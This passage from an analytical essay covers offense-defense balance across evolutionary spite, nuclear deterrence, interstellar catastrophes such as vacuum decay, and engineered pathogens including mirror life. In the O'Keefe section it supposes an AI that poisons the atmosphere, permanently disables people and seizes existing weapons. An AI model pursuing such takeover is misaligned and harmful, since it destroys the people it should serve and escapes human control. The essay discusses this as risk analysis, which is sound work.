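An attacker's size matters in the same way. An attacker with a share s of all resources increases that share if it spends less than s/(1 − s) for each unit it destroys. With 1 percent of the total, it has to destroy more than 99 units for each one it spends. With 60 percent, the share aggressors gained through exploits in the earlier example, it needs to destroy only about two-thirds of a unit. This assumes that the aggressors act together, since otherwise each would prefer to leave the attack to another. If they do, modest profits in one domain could eventually make them large enough to benefit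 from destruction in another, even if destruction gained them almost nothing when they were small.

When the victim's land survives, the attacker's gain from the same weapon depends on who takes over the land. If all nine survivors in the first example divide it equally, each gets 0.11 units, and the attacker's net gain is 0.06 after subtracting the resources used in the attack. If the attacker prepares settlers in advance and claims the whole unit before anyone else arrives, its net gain is 0.95.

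### Spite and the number of rivals

Biologists call it spite when an animal harms itself in order to harm another more. W. D. Hamilton asked in 1970 whether evolution could ever produce such behaviour. According to his rule, selection favours a behaviour if

−C + RB > 0,

where C is now the cost to the animal that acts, B is the benefit to the animal it affects, and R is how closely related they are compared with other members of the population. Harm makes B negative, so spite can evolve only if R is negative as well. If the comparison includes the actor itself, everyone else is slightly less related to it than average, and R for a randomly chosen victim is −1/(N − 1). An animal could then afford to lose up to 1/(N − 1) for each unit of harm it did, which is the same limit as for the equal actors above.

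Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, accept the arithmetic but argue that the behaviour is selfish rather than spiteful. Harming others at random reduces competition for everybody, and about 1/N of the benefit returns to the animal that did the harm. The animal helps itself when this share is greater than what it loses by doing the harm. In their model, true spite requires the animal to target less related victims so that its relatives benefit.

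In competition between lineages, population size (N) matters more than the label "offense-dominant". One proposed case of spite was birds defending larger territories than they needed, simply to keep others out. In *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, Knowlton and Parker (1979) showed that such behaviour could persist once it was common, but that it would be slight in large populations. In the version Patel and colleagues analysed, the favoured territory size is 1/(aN), where a is the loss to a bird from each extra unit of territory. If a is 0.05, the favoured size is two units in a population of ten and a fifth of a unit in a population of 100.

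However, N should count only those who compete for the same resources. Male fig wasps fight over the females inside a single fig, so the wasps in other figs hardly matter to them. Similarly, a lineage might be one of millions but have only three neighbours that could reach the same unclaimed stars. It would then have far more reason to destroy one of them than if it were competing with the whole population.

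How selection compares competitors matters too. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, changed the Hawk-Dove game so that an animal's success depended partly on whether it did better than its particular opponent. They gave this one-on-one comparison a weight α between zero and one. The share of Hawks then settles at

(V/C) × (1 + α)/(1 − α),

until α reaches (C − V)/(C + V), beyond which Hawks take over completely.

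Morgan and Steiglitz tested this in a simulated population of 1,000, with a prize of 0.4 and an injury cost of 0.6. With α at zero, the population settled at 667 Hawks. With α at 0.1 it settled at 815, and at 0.2 no Doves were left. Harming a rival can therefore be an advantage in a large population if each contest decides which of two rivals survives. Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in real animals, though it might be larger for two civilisations competing for one star system that only they can reach.

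A newer model also weakens the link between spite and small populations. In *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, individuals damage the environment for later generations, regardless of who will suffer and to their own detriment. This behaviour evolved even with local populations of 50.

Examples of evolutionary spite are extraordinarily rare in nature, according to *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, partly because researchers struggle to rule out a later benefit to the animal and partly because harming outsiders is seldom the best way to help relatives. But actions that leave both sides worse off are surprisingly common among humans. The biology gives some reason to think pure destruction rarely spreads by selection, but it doesn't show that nobody will try it.

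### Does destruction count against defense?

The distinction between capture and destruction also came up in a discussion of *Can goodness compete?*, a talk the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave in July 2025. He worried about agents that value expansion for its own sake, which he called "locusts". People often told him they were confident that war in space would favour defense, and their confidence surprised him.

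One commenter thought it about 80 percent likely that space combat would favour defense "in most respects". Targets in space are far away and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first could protect their resources with a small fraction of them, while an attacker would have to send far more. But the commenter also noted that the most efficient giant structures might be easy to hit because they can't change course fast enough. To defend themselves, their owners would then have to build something safer but less productive.

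Another participant thought this view was inconsistent with the first commenter's taking vacuum decay seriously. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, and if somebody could trigger it, defense would not seem to have the advantage. The first commenter replied that defense dominance meant only that those who reach resources first can easily defend them against others who want them, and that vacuum decay was a separate category because nobody gains resources from it.

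The other participant suggested that an attacker might profit from the decay. An agent that wanted to use resources quickly could trigger it inside its own region. The surrounding space would then last only a short time, so agents with slower plans would value it less and might not fight as hard to keep it. The decay might also leave behind a new state that could support life and that some agent preferred. The first commenter accepted that this was possible in principle and that, among many uncaring actors, at least one might have a slight incentive to do it, and agreed that agents who wanted destruction for its own sake would be a problem.

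Defining defense dominance by whether first arrivals can keep their resources works reasonably well for asking whether aggressors gain share, since an attack that destroys everyone leaves no aggressor to benefit. It is much less useful for asking whether a lineage will survive. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk made this point, warning that vacuum decay might let agents with few resources destroy everything unless somebody could prevent it everywhere. The 80 percent estimate is a guess, and it is also less reassuring than it sounds, because defense could have the advantage in most respects while offense still had it in one domain like the exploits in the table.

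### When one breach opens another domain

Carlsmith also doubts that competitors can be ranked in a single order of strength. For example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. An aggressor with an advantage in one domain can try to keep the fight there, or use that advantage to weaken its victim's defenses in another.

Military planners know the second possibility well. In *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, Hammes (2021) argues that new sensors and cheap long-range weapons are shifting the advantage to the defender on land, in the air and in much of the sea. But he warns that a temporary advantage in one domain can allow a much more powerful attack from another. For example, jamming or blinding air defenses may not capture anything, but it can let the attacker's aircraft do far more damage. Physical attacks can also help an attacker in cyberspace. Software attacks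 have had limited success in causing lasting damage to networks, but missiles could destroy the cables, switches and processing centers that the networks depend on.

The invented numbers for conquest and exploits show how large this effect could be. Suppose the aggressor uses an exploit to switch off its victim's defenses instead of stealing anything. The exploit still works half the time and uses up 0.015, including the expected punishment. If it fails, the aggressor stays at home. If it works, the chance of a successful invasion rises from 5 to 50 percent. The invasion then returns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.10 − 0.05, or 0.10, and the whole plan returns

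0.5 × 0.10 − 0.015 = 0.035.

This is seven times the return from stealing with exploits, even though conquest alone loses 12.5 percent and the exploit now captures nothing. Aggressors growing by an extra 3.5 percent per period would go from 1 percent to half of all resources in about 134 periods. A defender that judged each domain separately would expect an invasion to lose the attacker resources and the exploit to do little harm.

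However, the plan works only if the exploit disables the defenses when the invasion can use the opening. If this happened one time in ten, the return would fall to −0.005. The aggressor needs it to happen more than 15 percent of the time to gain anything. Hammes considers such coordination very hard. Large operations on land and at sea take weeks to years, while cyber and electronic attacks can take effect in microseconds once everything is in place. He thinks attacks across domains will become more powerful but will be about ten times as hard to coordinate as a defense.

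An aggressor may also have to send its army before it knows whether the exploit will work. If it can't call off the invasion, its overall chance of success is 27.5 percent and the plan loses 2.75 percent on average. Defenders can also make the first step harder. According to Hammes, forces defending their own territory can communicate through fiber-optic cables, so an attacker that controlled the airwaves would be able to shut down much less.

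## Why a cheap weapon may go unused, and for how long

An aggressor may hold back a weapon that takes few resources to use because it fears retaliation or fears that the weapon would harm its own side. Fear of retaliation is best documented in the case of nuclear weapons.

### Retaliation in place of defense

No country has an affordable way to protect its cities against a large nuclear attack, so for an attacker that only wants to destroy, this domain has been offense-dominant for decades. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes how the American and Soviet arsenals grew to a peak of 70,000 warheads in 1986, more than enough to devastate civilisation. Yet in the 73 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nobody detonated another nuclear weapon in war, and no state used its nuclear weapons to conquer its rivals. Only nine states had nuclear weapons by then, and as far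 as anyone knew, no terrorist group had ever had one.

The usual explanation for why a cheap weapon goes unused is deterrence. A country that cannot stop a missile can still discourage its launch by threatening ruinous retaliation. The retaliation doesn't have to be certain. Suppose a first strike would add 10 percent to the attacker's resources, while retaliation would destroy everything the attacker has. The attacker loses resources on average if the chance of retaliation is above about 9 percent. If the strike would double the attacker's resources, the chance has to be above 50 percent for the attacker to lose on average.

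Deterrence is therefore easier when there is little to win, which makes it hard to know how much it has contributed to peace. Bostrom notes that some scholars of international relations believe conquest has become much less profitable in the post-industrial era and that this has helped to keep the peace. He imagines new technology making land or raw materials more valuable again, in which case the same weapons might deter less.

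To retaliate, the victim also needs weapons that survive the first strike. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had reasonably secure forces. Missiles on submarines helped especially, because an attacker had little hope of destroying a whole fleet at once. Keeping bombers in the air around the clock also protected them, but it was very expensive and raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack. Hardened silos protected missiles too, but a side with enough missiles in silos would have had the means to disarm the other.

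This stability depended on technical facts that could have been different. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect, and warheads are so fragile that one explosion destroys others far away. Whoever struck first would survive almost unharmed, or at least expect to. Each side might then attack simply because it feared the other was about to.

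To retaliate, the victim also has to know who attacked. A missile usually reveals where it came from, but other weapons may not. In the example with a 10 percent gain, suppose that the victim's forces survive 60 percent of the time, which is easily enough to deter the attack if the victim can identify the attacker. If it can do so only one time in ten, the chance of retaliation falls to 6 percent and the attacker gains 3.4 percent on average, so the same forces no longer deter the attack.

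Finally, it helped that very few people could start a nuclear war. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, anyone can make one from glass, metal and a battery. Threats would not deter everyone, because some people would act out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom calls actors who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". If one person in a million is like this, the chance that a group of nine national leaders includes one is about one in 100,000. The chance is 63 percent for a million randomly chosen people and almost 100 percent for ten million.

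### How much 73 quiet years can prove

Since the Cold War ended, researchers have used opened archives and retired officials' testimony to uncover incidents that seem to have repeatedly brought the world close to nuclear war. How close it came is still disputed. According to Bostrom, some scholars think that avoiding nuclear war took a good deal of luck.

The absence of nuclear war so far does not show that the yearly risk is tiny. If the risk had been 1 percent every year, the chance of going 73 years without a nuclear war would have been about one in two, and at 4 percent it would have been about one in twenty. These risks would have very different consequences from a yearly risk of one in a million, but only over periods much longer than anyone has observed. At 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 1,000 years is about 0.004 percent.

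The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that an offense-dominant domain need not quickly reward aggression, but much weaker evidence about a period of thousands of years. Deterrence, like strong defense, does not shrink an aggressive state that waits, which can attack later if its victims lose the ability to retaliate.

### Weapons that threaten their owners

An attacker may hold back a weapon because of self-exposure, even if the victim is too weak to respond. Self-exposure is the degree to which an attacker's own weapon, or a copy of it, can harm the attacker. Stateground's pathogens created self-exposure because the disease might have spread back across the border. The atomic bomb created it because other states could copy the weapon. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States built the first. Spies helped, but Bostrom reports that the Soviet programme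 would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks a technology that makes attacking easier than defending may change the balance of power very little, because every attacker is also a defender. Invaders later have to hold what they conquered, and hackers have secrets of their own to protect. The share of the world's population killed in conflicts each year has varied enormously since 1400 but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to tanks and aircraft. Tabarrok tentatively offers his argument as an explanation for this.

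Tabarrok was writing about whether AI would give attackers a decisive advantage. Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, agreed that the question was important but found the history less reassuring. He first objected to using worldwide deaths to measure the balance, because it differs from one pair of opponents to another and is at best loosely related to total deaths. There may be more wars when attack has the advantage, but wars may last longer and kill more people when defense has it, as the First World War did.

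O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land. He is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful political units of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. This comparison makes it hard to believe that conquest rarely benefited the conquerors, though it doesn't isolate the effect of weapons, because farming, trade and better administration also helped states grow.

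O'Keefe also points out that the deadliest wars have become deadlier. No conflict on the graph killed more than 100 people per 100,000 before 1600, but several per century have since then. A reader suggested that this may be because more countries now fight at the same time, not because wars have become more destructive for the countries fighting them. By the reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population, but it barely affected the worldwide death rate because it involved one small country. The world wars involved much of the planet at once. O'Keefe accepted the point. The explanation is only partly reassuring, because a lineage that relies on distant relatives to survive a war needs those relatives to stay out of it.

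### A short advantage and a one-sided weakness

Tabarrok could be right about the long-run average but wrong about who survives. O'Keefe adds that states have struggled to keep new technology secret, so an attacker should expect rivals to copy its weapon and has good reason to look for a defense. But he argues that a conquered people gains nothing when its conqueror later faces the same weapon. Attackers have destroyed or absorbed many societies while they had an advantage. An attacker that expects its advantage to be brief has more reason to attack soon.

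Suppose there are eleven equally rich lineages, and one of them invents a weapon that the others will need five years to copy or block. If it absorbs one rival a year, it will hold six of the eleven original shares after five years, or about 55 percent of the total. If all the survivors then have unbreakable defenses, it keeps that share indefinitely, even though its rivals have caught up.

A temporary advantage doesn't always lead to aggression. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union. The advantage has to be large enough for its holder to finish a conquest before it expires, and the holder has to want the conquest.

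O'Keefe's most important reply is that an attacker may not share the victim's weakness. He imagines an AI that makes the atmosphere unbreathable. People would need sealed, controlled environments to survive. Building these would take enormous resources and would probably come too late for most people, and the environments might eventually fail. The AI would hardly endanger itself, provided it no longer needed human labour to keep running. It would also have no reason to develop a defense against its own weapon.

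The victims could perhaps copy the poison, but it would be useless against their attacker. O'Keefe lists several ways an AI might avoid having to defend even against a weapon that could hurt both sides. The AI might keep the weapon secret for longer than a human state could, rely on science that people would struggle to understand, or build something that people could not operate. It might also permanently disable people before they had time to respond.

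The same reasoning applies to any two lineages that depend on different things. An attacker is most exposed to its own weapon when its opponent is similar, as when two human armies breathe the same air and eat the same crops. This exposure weakens as lineages become less alike, and over millions of years they might become very different. It is also weak if the attacker has no use for the place it ruins. One reader of O'Keefe's essay observed that human victors almost always hope to live in what is left, so wars between humans may be poor evidence about opponents who don't.

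That reader also pointed out that people already have the means to make the planet unfit for civilisation, and that the defense so far has been to persuade them not to use it. O'Keefe, who thought this meant mainly nuclear weapons, replied that the balance would still matter. For example, an AI might try to seize control of existing weapons, and people would need to know whether they could prevent it. Because an aggressor can use weapons it doesn't own, a state's deterrent can endanger the state itself.

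### A disaster from which nobody gains

Retaliation and self-exposure restrain an attacker that wants to be better off afterwards, but not one that is willing to die, and they cannot prevent an accident. If a weapon is destructive enough, one such attack or accident is enough to cause a catastrophe. This argument doesn't depend on selection, because it holds even if aggressive lineages gain nothing and don't become more common.

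Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

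The hypothesis applies to what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no reliable mechanism solves global problems when vital national interests are at stake. The world also has many actors with a wide range of motives, including a few who would accept their own ruin.

A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom considers a bomb of a few kilotons that five semi-skilled people could build in a year, and thinks most cities would probably escape. If the same team could make something that killed billions from a single release, he expects that civilisation would be destroyed within a few years. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

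Good intentions would not remove the danger of accidents. Before the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo, scientists calculated that the bomb would yield 6 megatons. They assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the reaction, but it contributed more than the other, and the yield was 15 megatons. Twelve years earlier, Manhattan Project scientists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

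### One event among 100 million star systems

Settling other planets would protect a civilisation from most of these disasters. A nuclear war on Earth, for example, would not harm anyone near another star. But Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a few disasters might spread from star to star. Each new settlement is one more place where such a disaster could begin. Stone discusses ten candidates, and three are especially relevant here.

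Self-replicating machines could travel between stars, build copies of themselves from local material and attack any civilisation they found. Strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter, might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Colliding neutron stars or an extremely advanced civilisation might produce it. Stone thinks such a civilisation could probably contain it, though perhaps only after heavy losses.

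Vacuum decay would destroy anything that could be used to contain it. Empty space may not be in its most stable state. If any region decayed to a more stable one, the change would spread outwards at almost the speed of light. Inside that region, the laws of physics would be so different that matter as we know it could not exist, as Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* explains. Physicists' best current estimates suggest that this is extremely unlikely to happen by chance, but they don't show whether somebody could cause it.

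Stone guessed how likely each threat was to be physically possible, and how likely it was to end a galactic civilisation if it began. The last column is the product of the two guesses.

| Candidate | Possible | Fatal if it began | Possible and fatal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |

If the three guesses were independent, the chance that at least one threat is real and fatal would be about 90 percent. That figure is just one person's opinion about physics and technology that nobody understands yet.

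The rest of the argument is arithmetic. Let p be the chance that one star system starts such a disaster in a given year, N the number of independent systems and T the number of years. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

If each of 100 million systems has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the disaster each year, the chance that it happens is about 10 percent after one year, 63 percent after ten and more than 99 percent after fifty. For a 90 percent chance of avoiding the disaster for a billion years, each system's yearly risk would have to be about one in a quintillion (10⁻¹⁸). Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end suffering across the galaxy, but he argues that motives hardly matter if there are enough systems and enough time.

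These figures give the chance that a disaster begins, but its effects would arrive much later. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so even a disaster spreading at nearly the speed of light would take tens of thousands of years to reach most of it. The delay would be little help against vacuum decay, because the first sign of it would arrive at almost the same time as the decay. Machines that travel more slowly would give distant systems time to prepare.

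### Are the candidates real?

*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of physicists about the most extreme candidate. The survey had 20 respondents, according to *Vacuum Decay*, a summary of the results. On average, they gave a 46 percent chance that empty space is metastable, meaning that it could decay, but their answers fell evenly into three groups, at 0 to 10 percent, 50 percent and 70 to 95 percent.

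Respondents gave an average probability of 19 percent that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay of empty space, if empty space is metastable. A slim majority considered this chance negligible, while a substantial minority thought it was high. Multiplying 19 percent by their average probability that empty space is metastable gives about 9 percent, but this is a rough estimate because the same people may have given high answers to both questions.

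Stone's estimate of 50 percent is much higher. He said a respondent had convinced him that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Lukas Finnveden disagreed. He pointed out that physicists can predict how a black hole with a mass of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms would behave, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. A lower-energy state of space might likewise be possible but unreachable.

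Finnveden doubts most of the other candidates too. He expects that an advanced civilisation could watch for hostile self-replicating machines and destroy them before they became numerous enough to threaten it. Stone's entries for superintelligent AI and hostile aliens depend on attack having the advantage in space, but Finnveden thinks defense is more likely to have it, partly because distant targets can dodge. Of the candidates, vacuum decay worries him most.

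He also expects people to solve the problem before it becomes serious. Interstellar settlement is slow and difficult, so very capable AI will probably come first and have plenty of time to work on the problem, provided people can make such AI do what they want. Settlers might, for example, travel with AI monitors that stop them from starting a disaster. Stone agreed with most of this but worried about ships that leave early. A single expedition able to send out further expeditions could eventually fill the galaxy, and somebody would have to catch up with it.

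### When the risks are linked or keep falling

The formula's conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that p is constant and the systems are independent. Suppose instead that every system has inherited the same values. There is a 95 percent chance that these values make all of them unwilling and unable to start a disaster, and a 5 percent chance that each has a yearly risk of one in 50 million. The average yearly risk per system is still one in a billion, but the chance of a disaster within ten years is only about 5 percent, and it hardly rises over longer periods.

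In his follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), Stone similarly writes that if every star system ran the same program, the chance of a disaster would be close to either zero or one. He considers moral agreement one of the strongest reasons for optimism. Advanced civilisations would only need to agree to avoid experiments that might destroy everyone.

The risk might also fall with time. If h₁ is the chance of a disaster in the first century, h₂ the chance in the second if none has happened yet, and so on, then the chance of surviving forever is

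(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

If each of these risks is below 100 percent, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the risks add up to a finite sum. Suppose the risk is 10 percent in the first century and halves each century after that. The risks add up to 20 percent, and the chance of surviving forever is about 81 percent. If the risk stayed at 10 percent, the chance of surviving just the first ten centuries would be about 35 percent.

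A risk can fall too slowly to leave a lasting chance of survival. Suppose the risk in each century is 10 percent divided by the number of that century, so it is 10 percent in the first, 5 percent in the second and 3.3 percent in the third. The sum of these risks grows without limit, and the chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero, although far more slowly than under a constant risk. The chance of surviving a million years is about 37 percent, and for a billion years it is about 19 percent.

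In a growing civilisation, the risk per system has to fall faster, because these are total risks for all its systems together. If the number of systems doubles every century while the risk per system halves, the total stays the same. But the number of systems can't keep doubling at that rate. Settlement can't spread faster than light, so the number of settled systems eventually grows no faster than the cube of time. If the risk per system kept halving every century, the total risk would then fall quickly enough for its sum over all centuries to be finite.

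The risk per system also has to keep falling toward zero. If it levelled off at one in a trillion per century, 100 million systems would have an even chance of a disaster within about 700,000 years. Whether it falls far enough depends on why it falls. Better monitoring might still miss a few attempts, whereas a discovery that vacuum decay is physically impossible would remove that risk completely.

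### What prevention would require

In his first essay, Stone listed six requirements for a system of government that could prevent these disasters. It would have to spread ahead of settlers, or at least with them, and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would need to know every way such a disaster could happen, observe every relevant activity and have the power to stop it. It would also have to find emerging alien civilisations and work with them or absorb them. He wrote that knowing everything, seeing everything and being able to stop anyone "basically describe God". He admitted that the plan had "very authoritarian vibes", and proposed a ban on interstellar travel until somebody solved these problems.

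His follow-up is more cautious about the threat. His estimate of the chance that such disasters are possible and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 percent. He had earlier expected wars between star systems to favour attackers, but now thinks fundamental physics will favour defenders. A defensive advantage would help little against vacuum decay, so he looks for ways to make the actors in space less powerful, more alike or fewer.

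Limiting how much energy and matter each civilisation may own would make civilisations less powerful. If triggering vacuum decay takes the energy of 100 stars, nobody would be allowed to own that many. The limit would not stop a disaster that needs little energy, and several civilisations could pool what they have. An enforcer would therefore need more resources than anyone else, and would probably have to monitor communications and draw borders. Stone sees a deep tension between such an enforcer and free will. The enforcer might also become corrupt, change its values or cause the disaster itself.

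Civilisations could instead agree to act together against anyone who exceeded the limit. That avoids a single ruler, but among billions of civilisations a few would probably ignore the rule and combine their resources. Another proposal is to build monitoring into everyone's infrastructure. The system would delete irrelevant data and raise the alarm if somebody began preparing a disaster, leaving others to act on it. This would be less intrusive, provided the deletion worked and nobody could change what counted as relevant.

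The founders could make civilisations less different by sending the same AI systems to every star and updating them from a central location, but a fault at the centre could then spread everywhere. Civilisations would be less numerous if people stayed in one system, or if they sent out only machines to gather resources and lived in virtual worlds from which nobody could affect the outside. Staying in one system gives up most of what space offers. Sending machines keeps the resources but leaves control of the physical world with whoever runs the machines.

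Stone declines to choose a plan and says that any plan made today is likely to be very bad. If aliens exist, some of the more cautious plans become less attractive, because a civilisation that stayed small would have little influence over what other civilisations did.

Bostrom describes a similar problem on a single planet. He sees little promise in stopping technological development or changing the range of human motives. That leaves much stronger policing and global governance, which for the worst inventions might mean constant surveillance of everyone. Strong defense was appealing partly because it let each group live as it liked without treaties or inspectors. If anybody could use a weapon that nobody could block, groups would need inspectors again, even if every border were secure against conquest.

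Central control would also have to pass the test Stone applies to independent star systems. A single enforcer reduces N from 100 million to one, but if it had a constant 0.1 percent chance per century of failing disastrously, it would still have a 63 percent chance of doing so within 100,000 years.

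## Engineered pathogens

Nuclear deterrence has benefited because very few actors can build a bomb and a missile can usually be traced to whoever launched it. More actors may be able to make an engineered pathogen, and an attack with one may be hard to trace. The pathogen can also spread without further effort by the attacker, which is the main reason people call biology offense-dominant.

### A weapon that copies itself

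An attacker who uses a contagious disease has to cause only the first few infections, because the victims then infect others. The defender has to notice the outbreak, find its cause, develop a vaccine or treatment, and deliver it to perhaps billions of people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls this an asymmetry between attack and defense. He fears AI misuse most in biology, and he expects a disease to do much of its damage before the response begins unless the response is extremely fast.

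Slowing the spread of a disease can help as much as delivering a vaccine sooner. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases and doubles every four days, and a vaccine takes 100 days to reach people. Cases would double 25 times in that period, reaching more than three billion if nothing slowed the spread. If the vaccine took only 20 days, cases would double five times and reach 3,200. The total would also be 3,200 if the vaccine still took 100 days but cases doubled every 20 days.

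The asymmetry also depends on what the attacker wants. A disease may be a cheap way to kill many people, but it is a poor way to kill particular people, and it can't hold territory. Amodei himself says such attacks might be unappealing because victims are hard to choose and attackers could infect themselves. An attacker who wanted to kill everyone would face another difficulty, because natural diseases hardly ever wipe out their hosts.

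### Why diseases seldom kill off their hosts

A pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to spread to the next one. Roy Anderson and Robert May, who studied the mathematics of infectious disease, developed this observation into a theory of how deadly a disease should become. In a simple version, β is the number of people an infected person infects per day when nobody is immune, γ is the daily rate at which infected people recover, and α is the daily rate at which the disease kills them. An infection then lasts 1/(γ + α) days on average, and each case infects

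R = β/(γ + α)

other people. R is the reproduction number. The disease spreads if R is above one and dies out if it is below one.

Suppose infected people recover at a rate of 0.1 per day. A strain that kills nobody and infects 0.15 people per day has an R of 1.5. A more aggressive strain might infect 0.3 people per day but kill at a rate of 0.05 per day, so that a third of its victims die. Its R is 2, so it spreads better than the harmless strain. An even more aggressive strain might infect 0.45 people per day but kill at a rate of 0.4 per day, so that 80 percent of its victims die. Its R is only 0.9, because its victims die before they can infect enough others. This is the virulence trade-off, in which selection favours a strain that harms its hosts somewhat but not too much.

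Selection for milder strains may come too late to save most hosts. Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits, and at first the virus killed more than 99 percent of those it infected. Milder strains took over within a few years, much as the theory predicts, but by then most of the country's rabbits were dead.

The trade-off describes which strains win after competing for many generations. Somebody who built a weapon would not need it to win that competition, or to be circulating a century later. The trade-off is also only a tendency. Without treatment, HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but it has spread for decades because infected people usually live for years before they become seriously ill.

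The trade-off gives a species little protection if the pathogen can also live in another. The amphibian chytrid fungus, which attacks the skin of frogs and salamanders, has contributed to the decline of hundreds of species and seems to have wiped out dozens. American bullfrogs and some other species can carry it with little harm, so it can persist in a pond where a more vulnerable species has become rare and go on infecting the last of them.

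Even so, exterminating humanity would be much harder than devastating it. A disease that infected everyone and killed 99 percent of them would leave about 80 million people alive, and a real disease would probably miss some isolated groups. But an attacker who wanted the victims' land would not need to kill all of them.

### Mirror life

Mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism, might escape the trade-off entirely, because it could live in many hosts and perhaps outside them. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right hand. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that natural life almost exclusively uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Mirror life would use the reverse. Nobody has made such an organism, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because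 it would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries published a warning about mirror life in the journal Science. Immune systems have evolved to recognise natural bacteria, so mirror bacteria might evade them and cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check might also be unable to attack the mirror forms, which could then spread through the environment like an invasive species and do irreversible damage. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

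Defense would be especially difficult. According to WHO, only a few existing antibiotics would be likely to work. Researchers should be able to develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but producing and distributing them quickly would be very hard. Protecting every other species at risk would probably be impossible, so people who filtered the air in their homes might still lose the crops they depend on.

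It is uncertain how much harm mirror life would do. Amodei describes a worst case in which it destroys all life on Earth. But The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the available nutrients. British government advisers have also suggested that its reversed structure might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Kazakh news report. Nobody can test these possibilities directly without making the organism.

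Several of the scientists behind the warning had once hoped to create mirror life. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* reports that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, had taken preliminary steps towards a mirror cell before conversations with biosecurity experts raised grave concerns. The scientists invited others to challenge their analysis, but the main response so far has been agreement. In June 2025, nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists, officials and funders met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, where the scientists and ethicists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium and that several American funders have said they will not pay for such work.

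The debate has since turned to at what stage research should stop. Few people want to ban individual mirror molecules, because the body breaks them down slowly and they could make longer-lasting medicines. But some scientists want to prohibit mirror ribosomes, which would build mirror proteins. Slides from a US National Academies meeting suggest preventing the creation of mirror genomes and monitoring who buys certain materials.

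The WHO estimates that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away and would require large investments. But according to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that further progress could make it cheaper and put it within reach of more actors.

Mirror life used as a weapon would put any attacker who relied on crops or an ordinary immune system in extreme danger, wherever they released it. Nobody would therefore gain from such an attack, unless the attacker were a machine or something else without those vulnerabilities.

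### Blocking a disease nobody has identified

A vaccine has to match a particular pathogen, but an air filter removes particles whatever they contain. Filters can be installed before an attack, so defenders avoid the delay that gives attackers the advantage in biology.

A barrier doesn't have to stop every infection. If each case would infect R others, the disease stops spreading once transmission falls by more than

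1 − 1/R.

The threshold is 50 percent for an R of 2 and 90 percent for an R of 10. Several measures can reach it together. If one measure blocks 70 percent of transmission and another independently blocks 70 percent of the rest, 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3) gets through. Together they block 91 percent, which lowers R from 10 to 0.9.

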